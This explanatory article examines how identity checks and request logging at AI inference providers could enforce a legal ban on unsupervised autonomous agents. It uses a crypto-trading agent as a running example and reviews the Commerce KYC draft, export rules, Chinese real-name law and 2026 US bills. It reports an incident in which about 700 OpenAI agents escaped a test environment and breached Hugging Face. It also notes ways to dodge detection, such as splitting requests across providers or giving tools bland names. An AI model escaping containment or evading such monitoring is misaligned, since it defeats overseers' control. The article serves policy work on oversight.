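# Customer Identification and Usage Logging at AI Providers as a Way to Enforce Limits on Autonomous AI

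## What a ban on autonomous AI would ask of providers

Customer identification and usage logging at AI providers is a proposed way to enforce legal limits on autonomous AI, meaning AI systems that act for long periods without human direction. Companies that run AI models for customers would verify each customer's identity, keep records of customers' requests, and search those records for patterns that suggest a forbidden use. Banks have had similar duties for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

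### Why inference is the place to look

A developer trains an AI model by using large numbers of specialized processors to set its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Each chatbot answer requires inference, as does each decision by an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text. Companies that run models for others are called inference providers. A customer's software usually sends requests to the model through an interface called an API, and the provider bills by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long.

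The difference between a chatbot and an agent arises almost entirely at inference. A chatbot replies and waits for the next message. To make an agent from the same model, a programmer puts it in a loop in which a program sends the model a goal and a description of the situation, the model replies with an action, and the program carries out the action, sends back the result and asks for the next step. The loop can run for a minute or a month. Programmers call the surrounding software scaffolding, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, attributes such a system's capability as much to the scaffolding as to the model.

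Inspecting a training run reveals little about whether customers will use the model autonomously. An inspector could learn how much computation the run took, and perhaps that the developer had trained the model to use tools, which would suggest that it suits agent work. But the developer may sell that same model to a school for homework help and to a trading firm for unattended trading.

Existing rules, however, apply to training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari points out that neither places any obligation on inference.

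### Who sees what

A four-person firm might trade cryptocurrency with an AI agent. It subscribes to a trading product, sets a goal and a loss limit, and connects the product to its exchange account. The product then trades without human approval. Every five minutes, day and night, it gathers prices and news and sends the model four requests: summarize the news, review the holdings, choose a trade, and check the order. That makes 288 rounds and 1,152 requests a day.

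The trading product is a wrapper, which passes its users' requests to another company's model under the product maker's own account. The wrapper company buys inference from a cloud platform, which offers a developer's model on rented processors. The platform rents them from a compute provider, a company whose customers can run software of their choice on its processors.

| Party | Role in the example | What it can see | What it cannot see |
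|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model and licenses it to the platform | Whatever totals the platform reports | Individual requests and their senders |
| Cloud platform (the inference provider) | Runs the model and answers requests | The wrapper company's account, the timing and size of requests, and their text if it keeps it | The trading firm's name, and whether anyone supervises the agent |
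| Compute provider | Rents processors to the platform | Hours of processor use, network traffic, the general type of work | The text and purpose of requests |
| Wrapper company | Sells the trading product | The firm's account, its goal and settings, the link to the exchange | Whether anyone at the firm is watching |
| End user | The trading firm | All of its own conduct | The records that the other companies keep |

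Real arrangements vary. Some developers run their own models in their own data centers, which puts the top three rows in one company. The firm could write its own loop instead of using a wrapper. The chain may also include a reseller, which sells access to models or processors that someone else runs. The firm could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on a rented machine without an inference provider.

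The platform's main evidence is its request log. The log always holds some metadata about each request, such as the account, the time, the number of tokens and the tools called. It may also hold the request's text, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention arrangement.

As the table shows, enforcement is awkward because the party that knows for certain whether a human is in charge is the suspect. The platform could stop the agent within seconds, but only by shutting the wrapper company's account, which would also cut off all of that company's law-abiding customers.

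### What the law would prohibit

Tech Policy Press cites a common definition on which agentic systems "perceive context, set and update goals, plan, and take action" through tools. As a definition of a forbidden thing, that is far too wide, since it covers a shopping assistant that someone uses for ten minutes. A prohibited autonomous deployment, in general terms, is an AI system that someone has set to act toward goals with less human direction than the law in question requires. For a provider to enforce it, the law would have to be more exact. A workable version has three conditions, all of which must hold:

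- the system runs for longer than a set period without human input;
- it has the power to act on outside systems, for example by moving money, sending messages or changing code on other people's computers;
- no responsible person is in a position to notice what it is doing and stop it.

Suppose the set period is 24 hours. The trading agent meets all three conditions on its second day. A program that summarizes a law firm's documents every night for a year also runs unattended, but it is lawful because it cannot act on anything outside. A coding agent that works for two days on a company's software is also lawful if an engineer receives its alerts and can halt it.

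A legislature would also have to decide harder cases, such as whether one of the four traders gives human input by pressing "continue" each morning without reading anything, or whether an employee who has a stop button but is asleep is in a position to use it. The answers matter a great deal to a provider, because a request log records timing and tool use but shows little about supervision. A person who watches an agent attentively and never intervenes sends the provider nothing.

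No general ban of this kind is in force, though the idea has advocates. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow with the control that users hand over. Most proposals for outright prohibition, however, have a different target. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. That bill concerns how capable a system is, regardless of who directs it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would halt training runs above a compute threshold, with KYC checks on buyers of computing power as one of its tracing tools. Such a pause would not affect the four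 traders, because the model they use already exists.

### The precedent in banking

Governments have long made private companies check on their own customers. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and telephone companies in some countries must retain records of calls. The most developed case is banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what US law requires of banks. A bank must identify its customers, assess the risk each one presents, and examine the riskier ones more closely. When the customer is a company, the bank must identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank must then keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

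Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers began to split large sums into smaller ones across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring.

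The duties are also expensive, and companies bear most of the cost. By one estimate, financial-crime compliance cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, while the 2024 federal budget allotted FinCEN $229 million. The first figure covers much more than identity checks, but a ratio of nearly 180 to 1 helps explain why legislators like the method.

Egan and Heim proposed extending know-your-customer rules to compute providers, and Microsoft had already called for something similar. Their scheme would apply only to customers above a threshold of computing power, set at about the level needed to train the leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4, one such model, cost an estimated $50 million, so very few customers would reach the threshold. The compute provider would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing power was for, watch for use that did not match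 the stated purpose, and report customers matching a government list of high-risk traits. It could measure a customer's computing power without reading their code or data, because it already counts processor hours for billing, and these convert directly into operations. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

Egan and Heim did not cover inference, beyond noting that oversight of deployment might become a policy tool later. In a footnote, they imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing power, and they want providers to confirm that anyone renting processors is a legitimate legal entity. This identity check would stop a runaway agent from opening an account unless it could use a human's name.

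### Four jobs for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond identity checks and describes four roles for providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The paper focuses on the small group of companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. The roles also fit the trading agent, though some fit better than others.

As a securer, the provider protects the model from theft. This matters to an autonomy ban because a thief who copies the parameters can run the model where no provider keeps a log. As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who used what and when. This takes little active effort, and the records may go unused until an investigator asks who was behind a series of trades. As a verifier, the provider must actively check whether the wrapper company is real and whether the company's use of the model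 matches what it told the platform. As an enforcer, the provider slows, limits or cuts off access.

Heim and colleagues also rated how feasible each role is. They call record keeping highly feasible because providers already do it, and they say the same of closing a customer's account. They think a compute provider can probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference and add up the operations each used. But without access to the customer's code or data, the provider cannot check the details of a job, such as what the code does, and cannot currently shut down just one misbehaving model.

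That limit is a severe problem for a ban on autonomy, because "large-scale inference" can describe either a homework chatbot or ten thousand trading agents, and the compute provider can't tell which one a customer is running. The inference provider can tell, because the requests pass through its systems in readable form. Heim and colleagues put services that offer ready-made models outside their scope, remarking only that the four roles could still help if governments wanted to regulate them, but a ban on autonomy would have to start with those services.

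### From a few training runs to millions of requests

Ansari argues that the case for using providers as intermediaries "transfers cleanly to inference" but that nobody has worked out how this would operate in practice. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while inference providers receive a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

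The most basic loss is the compute threshold. Egan and Heim could ignore nearly every customer because dangerous training runs were enormous, but an unattended agent can use far less compute. Suppose that each of the trading agent's 1,152 daily requests uses 3,000 tokens, counting both input and output, for a total of about 3.5 million tokens a day. A common rule of thumb puts inference at two operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would perform about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations a day for the agent, or 2.5 × 10²⁰ a year. Some 40,000 such agents, together sending 46 million requests a day, would have to run all year to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A rule that covered only heavy users would miss all 40,000 firms, and a threshold low enough to include them would also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

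Without a size threshold, the provider must search its request logs for patterns that suggest a particular kind of use, such as requests at even intervals through the night. This is usually called usage-pattern analysis. A compute provider can be fairly sure of its count of processor hours, but an inference provider will sometimes have to guess from these patterns, and most of the customers it guesses about will have done nothing wrong.

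There is also less time to intervene. A large training run takes weeks or months, so a developer can notify the government in advance and an official can ask questions. An agent can empty an account between two of its five-minute rounds. An agent's work is also easier to split among companies. Training a large model requires many processors in one place, as Heim and colleagues observe, and dividing the run among several companies is awkward. An agent's requests are separate messages, so its owner can send one to each of four providers if the scaffolding keeps track of the answers.

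Monitoring inference requests also raises privacy objections that monitoring a training run does not, because the logs contain information about many individuals. Heim and colleagues were somewhat reassured that their customers were corporations, since data protection law such as the EU's protects individuals much more strictly than companies.

Ansari lists twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds that fifteen have a technical basis in commercial use today. The rating measures only whether a major provider runs the underlying technology, not whether it would work as enforcement. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms are ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment; a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Still, the result is plausible for a case like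 the trading firm, whose owners want to trade and are not especially skilled at hiding.

### The American bills of 2026

Congress began to consider AI agents seriously in the summer of 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) puts their number at about 700.

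Customer identification does not suit the incident well, because OpenAI was testing its own models and there was no customer. Only a logging requirement that covered a company's internal use could have produced evidence for an enforcer. Heim and colleagues had argued on similar grounds that AI companies should not escape oversight by labeling their computing as internal.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day of OpenAI's report. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), published by his office, describes a registry of trusted AI agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The purpose is closer to enabling autonomy than to restricting it through licenses. The bill would give people a right to send an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them, and would require large online platforms to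 let registered agents in.

Under the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Mark Warner's office, companies that offer agents could register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. People who run an agent only for themselves would also count as providers and have to register. The FTC could remove a company from the register if its agents broke their duties to users, and platforms could refuse unregistered agents. The draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers in any month of the past year.

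The draft would do little about the four traders. It would cover their exchange only if the exchange were a consumer platform above the 50-million threshold, and even then a registered agent could trade all night unsupervised. The draft has platforms check the agents that visit them, while a provider-enforced ban would have the provider of the agent's underlying model do the checking. The draft also requires agents to keep real-time records of their actions for the user's benefit, and it lets the user have those records deleted. Under a ban, the records would serve to check on the user, so they would be useless if the user could delete them.

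Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding every AI agent on an organization's network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access, according to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country," as IANS reported in *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

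*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards, unlike a driver's license, would be voluntary for most organizations, though federal contractors would face pressure to meet them. NIST would have a year to write them, and whoever owns the network where an agent operates would do the work of applying them. A hospital could use the standards to discover an agent that a software vendor had installed without telling anyone. The trading firm could use them to inventory its one agent, but it already knows about that agent. Saying "A pause is not a safeguard," Lawler has made explicit that he does not want a prohibition.

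Of the year's bills, the AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to provider enforcement. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) adds that the companies must also be able to cut off individual users and suspend accounts or uses that they deem risky. They would have to report certain incidents and preserve records for investigators. The bill generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring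 an emergency shutdown order from the Department of Homeland Security could cost a company $20 million a day.

That covers most of the enforcer's role and part of the record keeper's, but the bill does not require anyone to search for autonomous agents. A developer would have to be able to close the trading firm's account, although no one would have to find out that the firm exists or that its agent runs unattended. The government's emergency powers depend on a threat of catastrophic harm, which a small crypto portfolio does not pose.

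None of the three bills has become law. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Warner introduced it. Stanciuc reported that in mid-September senators of both parties expected no AI legislation to move. Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act hope the next Congress will advance it. However, President Trump had threatened before the elections to veto whatever a Democratic majority sent him. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce all three.

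## Identifying the customer

The bills of 2026 contain little about how a provider would establish who its customers are. The Commerce Department proposed the fullest American draft of such a procedure in January 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The draft covers US sellers of "infrastructure as a service", which includes compute providers. It would probably not cover a company that only offers access to a ready-made model, since its customers do not install any software. The department was mainly worried about foreign hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice that introduced the draft, describes how these hackers rent American servers for an attack and then move quickly to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers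 that may not know who the hackers are.

The duties therefore apply only to foreign customers. But a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, so it has to ask every customer some questions. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law, or anyone located in the country), the provider's duty ends there. A law against autonomous AI would have no reason to exempt Americans, so a provider enforcing one would have to complete the remaining steps for them too.

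### What the provider collects

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider must obtain a full legal name, a street address, the places from which the customer will use the service, the means of payment, an email address and a telephone number. A company must also name its beneficial owners and the jurisdiction where it was legally formed. The provider also records the IP address used for each login or administrative change, with the date and time. Only this record keeps growing after the account opens, and it can show that someone in another country manages an account registered in Ohio.

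That is much more than cloud companies used to ask for. When the department sought views in 2021, commenters said providers had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method.

AI companies now ask some business customers for more information. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a company may have to supply its registered name and address, a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorized to do so. OpenAI may check these against official business or tax records.

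### Checking the document and the face

Commerce would let providers verify identity with documents, other methods, or both. A provider that does not use documents might compare the customer's details with a company register or a credit file.

Individuals usually prove their identity with a photographed document and a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company checks some users of Claude, its AI model, through a contractor, Persona. The user holds a passport, driver's license or national identity card up to a camera. Anthropic refuses scans, screenshots and digital licenses, which are easier to alter than a physical card. Software in such systems reads the printed details, checks that they match each other and any machine-readable code, and looks for signs of tampering.

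The user may then have to take a live selfie. The software first tries to confirm that a person is in front of the camera, for instance from movement or the way light falls on the face. It then converts the selfie and the document photo into templates, which are lists of numbers describing the geometry of a face, and scores how similar they are. A score above a set cutoff counts as a match. Raising the cutoff stops more impostors but also rejects more honest people whose document photo is ten years old or whose webcam is poor.

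Anthropic says the process usually takes less than five minutes. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Users who fail can try again and then write to the company. OpenAI is stricter and will not override a result by hand or explain a particular decision, but applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

The Commerce draft largely lets providers decide how to handle failed identity checks, but it requires written procedures for refusing an account, allowing restricted or closely monitored use while a check is pending, and closing an account when verification fails. An autonomy ban would need a firmer rule about the waiting period, because an agent can do a lot in the three days a provider might take to resolve a problem with an unclear passport image.

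### Finding the people behind a company

Under the draft, a beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a customer, or who exercises substantial control over it. If the four traders hold equal shares in their firm, each has 25 percent and the provider must identify all four. If a fifth equal partner joins, each share falls to 20 percent, so none of them qualifies by ownership and the provider has to work out who has substantial control of the firm.

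Layers of companies make this harder. Suppose a trader owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the trading firm. The trader's indirect stake is 60 percent of 40 percent, or 24 percent, which is just under the threshold. But a 60 percent shareholder normally decides how the holding company votes, and so controls its whole 40 percent block. The words "owns or controls" therefore seem to cover this trader, but the provider can apply them only if it learns about the holding company.

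A provider may have to rely on the firm itself to learn who owns it. In March 2025 the US Treasury dropped a requirement that American companies report their owners to a federal registry, so a provider has mostly company documents and the owners' own statements to go on. The draft does require further inquiries about individuals when the ordinary checks fail or raise doubts.

### Recording the purpose

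The draft's list of required information omits what the customer intends to do, a surprising gap for anyone who wants to police how customers use AI. Egan and Heim had wanted compute providers to ask customers about this. OpenAI asks business customers about their activities or intended use, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to describe their organization and proposed uses.

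To help enforce a ban on autonomy, the customer form would have to follow the legal definition and ask how long the system will run without human input, which outside systems it can act on, and who receives its alerts and can stop it. A one-word answer such as "finance" would not be enough. A trading firm, for example, would have to give the name and telephone number of a person on duty at night, which the provider could check by calling during those hours.

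OpenAI also has a way to attach a purpose to individual requests. Its Daybreak program gives approved customers models that refuse fewer cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI, an approved organization turns on access for a named project, and its software must then select the Daybreak setting in each request. Without the setting, the usual safeguards apply. The program is for defensive work on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, and OpenAI tells customers not to enable it for customer-facing products or third parties. An inference provider could require a similar label on requests from unattended agents, so that it could tell from the request log which activity the customer had declared.

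### Repeating the check

Because an account's ownership and uses can change, the Commerce Department would require customers to report new beneficial owners and providers to re-verify customer information at intervals that depend on risk. Providers would keep identity records for at least two years after an account closes or someone last uses it. Every year they would certify their procedures to the department and attest that they had counted the customers they failed to verify.

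OpenAI repeats checks after certain events. Individual members of Daybreak have had to protect their accounts with a physical security key since October 1, 2026. A member who removes the key can lose access, and must then verify their identity again and reapply. For an autonomy ban, repeating checks after specific events is better than reviewing customers annually. Under an annual review, a firm that signs up in March to summarize news and connects its exchange account in April would go unexamined until the following spring.

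### What became of the Commerce draft

The draft extended these requirements to foreign resellers. An American provider would have to ensure that each reseller ran a written identification program, give the department a copy within 10 days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings. Such duties may not work for customers hidden behind an AI product, which is a separate problem.

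Most of the objections on record come from the 21 comments on the 2021 consultation, which the bureau summarized when it published the draft. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. Most expected substantial costs, and some thought verification would be futile because capable hackers would get around it. Others worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law, or warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the department used its proposed power to restrict accounts.

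The bureau's main concession was that a provider could avoid the identity checks entirely by running an approved program to detect abuse, with a list of warning signs, procedures for spotting them and a range of responses. The department was willing to accept less information about customers' identities in exchange for better monitoring of their behavior. That seems the right priority for enforcing a ban on autonomy, though a provider that found a problem would still need to know the customer's name.

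*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), published the day the comment period closed, raised further doubts about the draft. Cloud companies would probably have to rely on customers' own accounts of how they trained and tested models. Foreign governments might resent having details about their companies sent to Washington, and a group of French experts had already warned President Macron that the arrangement could entrench American dominance. The legal basis was also open to challenge, because both executive orders behind the draft relied on a 1970s emergency-powers law that also underpins US sanctions. That law concerns foreign threats and could hardly support identity checks on Americans at home, so a domestic scheme would need an act of Congress.

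Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none came, and AGORA still listed the draft as a proposal in March 2025. By then the 2023 executive order was no longer in force. That order was the legal basis for the draft's duties on foreign resellers and on reporting large training runs. The basic identity check came from an earlier order, issued in January 2021.

### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

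The government has since pursued customer identification mostly through export licenses. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the administration imposes KYC requirements country by country and case by case.

The clearest example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. The bureau now reviews applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it will deny them. To qualify, the exporter must submit the buyer's description of its know-your-customer procedures, which have to prevent remote use by military, weapons-related and blacklisted parties. The exporter must also list any intended remote users who are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Russia, Iran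 or five other places.

If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that the buyer observes the same restrictions on users and uses, and that it will not transfer the parameters of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users or without the bureau's authorization. The buyer also may not give the barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. This ban comes close to a customer check for inference, because someone who sends requests to a model has remote access to it. But the check compares names with lists of forbidden users, so a customer who is on no list can run an agent for a year without the rule requiring anyone to ask about it. The rule also operates on a different scale, since the bureau expected about 100 additional applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one.

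A second rule followed in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from renting chips in third countries that they may not import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The cutoff is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 570 chips at the January rule's upper limit of 21,000 units each, which is far more than one trading agent would use.

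### China's real-name rules

China checks the identity of nearly all users under a system that predates generative AI. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that provide internet access, telephone service, messaging or online publishing to obtain users' real identities, and forbids them to serve people who refuse. It also requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months.

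The Provisions on Deep Synthesis, which took effect in January 2023, apply the same principle to services that generate or alter text, images, sound and video. A provider verifies users by mobile phone number, identity card number, a company's social credit code or a national online identity service. It may not let unverified users publish information. It must review users' inputs and the system's outputs, and keep the related logs.

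Chinese AI companies can check every customer's identity cheaply by sending a code to the customer's phone, because Chinese telephone companies already register SIM cards to identified people. American providers have no equivalent, and would have to examine a document for each customer or pay a company like Persona to do it.

An April 2023 draft of China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, would have required providers to collect users' real identities. The final version, in force since August 2023, omits that clause, although the older laws still apply. The final version requires providers to act against users who break the law, keep records of such cases and report them. It also prohibits providers from collecting unnecessary personal information. The Measures cover companies that offer services to the public in China, including through an API, but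 not companies that use AI only internally.

These rules all mainly concern content and who is responsible for it. An investigator could use them to get the trading firm's identity quickly, along with six months of logs, but they don't limit how long the firm's agent may run on its own.

### Everyone, or only some customers

American AI companies check customers only when something prompts them to. It is not entirely clear what prompts Anthropic. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the ID requirement, effective July 8, applies to a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. The company's help page lists more triggers, including access to certain capabilities and routine "platform integrity" checks. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) describes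 the aims as preventing abuse, enforcing usage rules and meeting legal obligations.

OpenAI usually requires verification for access to its more capable models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that organizations first had to verify themselves to use advanced models, and that one person's identity document could be used to verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI has since tightened the rule so that a person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for one owner to collect many verified accounts.

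The strictest checks apply to the most dangerous abilities. Individuals who want special cybersecurity access from OpenAI must pass a government ID check and a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*; everyone else keeps ordinary access. For biology, OpenAI vets institutions. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialized model available only to eligible organizations, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes vetting that considers an institution's biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards."

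The principle works for autonomous AI only if the law sets the right trigger for identifying customers. Suppose the four traders stop using the wrapper, write their own loop and open an account directly with the cloud platform. Their agent uses about 3.5 million tokens a day, which at an assumed price of $2 per million would cost $7 a day, or roughly $210 a month.

| Who must verify | Is the trading firm checked? | Who else is checked |
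|---|---|---|
| Every customer | Yes, when it opens the account | Students, hobbyists and everyone else |
| Customers spending over $1,000 a month | No | Busy chatbots, document processors and other large users |
| Users of models with dangerous cyber or biological skills | No, since an ordinary model can trade | Security firms and laboratories |
| Customers whose software can act on outside systems | Yes, when it connects the exchange | Shops, software companies and others with agents, most of them supervised |

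Under universal checking, the firm submits its registration papers on Monday, and its four owners spend about twenty minutes between them verifying their identities with passports and selfies. They describe the business as investment research. The platform approves the account, the agent starts trading that evening, and by Wednesday it has broken the 24-hour limit. The platform has an accurate file on the firm but no reason to check it until a search of the logs picks out the account. It can then use the file to find out whom to call.

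A check based on tool access collects less information at first. The firm opens its account with an email address and a credit card, and uses the model to summarize news without having to show a passport. When its software first offers the model a tool for placing orders, the platform blocks that tool until the owners verify their identities and declare who will supervise the agent. The platform ends up with the same names as under universal checking, but it also has a specific promise about supervision, made just when the firm gained the power to do harm.

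This approach fails if the platform does not recognize the tool. Software can give an order-placing tool a bland name, or have the model write "buy 40" as plain text for another program to carry out. Checking every customer does not depend on recognizing tools, and customers cannot avoid it by staying under a threshold, as bank customers did by splitting their deposits.

Checking every customer's identity would turn away many more honest customers than checking only those who use tools that can act on outside systems. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 5 percent of which use such tools, and the check wrongly rejects 2 percent of honest customers. Checking everyone would turn away 20,000 honest customers, compared with 1,000 if the platform checked only the tool users. It would also create twenty times as many identity files to protect from thieves. Both percentages are invented, but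 checking only the tool users is the better design unless they make up a large share of customers. That share is growing, so the case for checking only them will weaken over time.

On balance, the tool-based trigger is the better choice because it follows a condition in the ban itself. A law could also require a basic record for all customers, using the contact and payment details that providers mostly hold already. Spending is a poor trigger on its own, but it is a reasonable supplement to the tool-based trigger for customers who run thousands of agents.

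### When the check is wrong, and when it is right

Neither Anthropic's help page nor OpenAI's gives a failure rate, but both list reasons honest people fail, such as blurry photos and expired documents. Providers can also make mistakes. In 2026 OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak accounts and asked the users to reapply. It apologized but did not say how many people were involved.

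Impostors are harder to count because a successful one looks like any other customer. They may present a false document, use a real person's stolen details, or pay someone to pass the check and hand over the account. The face comparison offers some protection against the first two methods but not the third, because the face, document and name all belong to the person who was paid.

The evidence about companies is better. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as would-be customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for a fee. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. The experiment is old, and several countries have since created ownership registers. But these firms were operating under international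 rules that had existed for years. A provider that accepts a certificate of incorporation is relying on whoever issued it, so a shell company with genuine papers and a hired director could pass the first steps of the Commerce procedure.

The trading firm needs none of this, because its papers are genuine, its owners are who they claim to be, and even a perfect check would approve it. The central limit of customer identification is that verifying who customers are does not show what they intend to do. Banks also know their customers' names and must still monitor their accounts. OpenAI evidently agrees, because it continues to block or reroute some requests from Daybreak members who have passed every check.

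With agents, even the link between the verified name and the account's actual user is weak. A person takes the selfie once, and after that the customer's software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a secret string of characters that any program can send at any hour. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use a physical security key, which protects human sign-ins, but an agent may run overnight without anyone signing in. For its most specialized cyber model, OpenAI also accepts requests only from internet addresses it has approved in advance, so a stolen API key alone is not enough to gain access. This ties requests to a known network, but the person who passed the check may no longer be there.

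## Keeping request logs

Once an account is open, the platform learns about its customer mainly from the requests that arrive. At 3:05 one morning, the four traders' agent, now connected directly to the platform, asks the model to choose a trade. The platform's record of that request might look like this:

| Kind | Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Account and API key | Account 5127, key 2 | Which customer is responsible |
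| Metadata | Time | March 4, 03:05:11 | Where the request falls in a pattern |
| Metadata | Source address | 203.0.113.7 | Which network sent it |
| Metadata | Model | Name and version | What the customer paid for |
| Metadata | Input tokens | 2,600, of which 1,900 from a cache | That most of the text repeats an earlier request |
| Metadata | Output tokens | 400, of which 310 for reasoning | How much work the model did |
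| Metadata | Tools offered | `get_price`, `place_order` | What the software may be able to do |
| Metadata | Tool called | `place_order` | What kind of action the model chose |
| Content | Instructions | "Trade this portfolio. Stop at a 5 percent loss." | The goal and its limits |
| Content | Material supplied | Prices, news, current holdings | What the agent is working on |
| Content | Details of the tool call | Buy 40 coins | The exact action |
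| Content | Answer and reasoning | Why the model chose to buy | The stated grounds for the action |

An investigator could show from the metadata alone that account 5127 sent 1,152 requests a day, in groups of four, every five minutes through the night. This pattern is good evidence that the agent meets the ban's first condition, running for a set period without human input, although a person could be approving the trades on another screen. The tool names are relevant to the second condition, the power to act on outside systems, but `place_order` might belong to a simulator that trades imaginary money, and the investigator would need the content to tell. The content might also happen to settle the third condition, supervision, for instance if the agent's instructions include paging a night manager.

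The line between metadata and content is not always clear. OpenAI separates customers' content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and structured output schemas. A schema is a template that a customer gives the model for its answers, and one with blanks for "coin", "buy or sell" and "quantity" reveals a lot about the customer's business.

Even a complete log covers only what passes through the provider's system. If the model outputs an instruction to place an order, the customer's own software places it. The provider sees the result only if that software includes it in its next request.

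### Records that providers already produce

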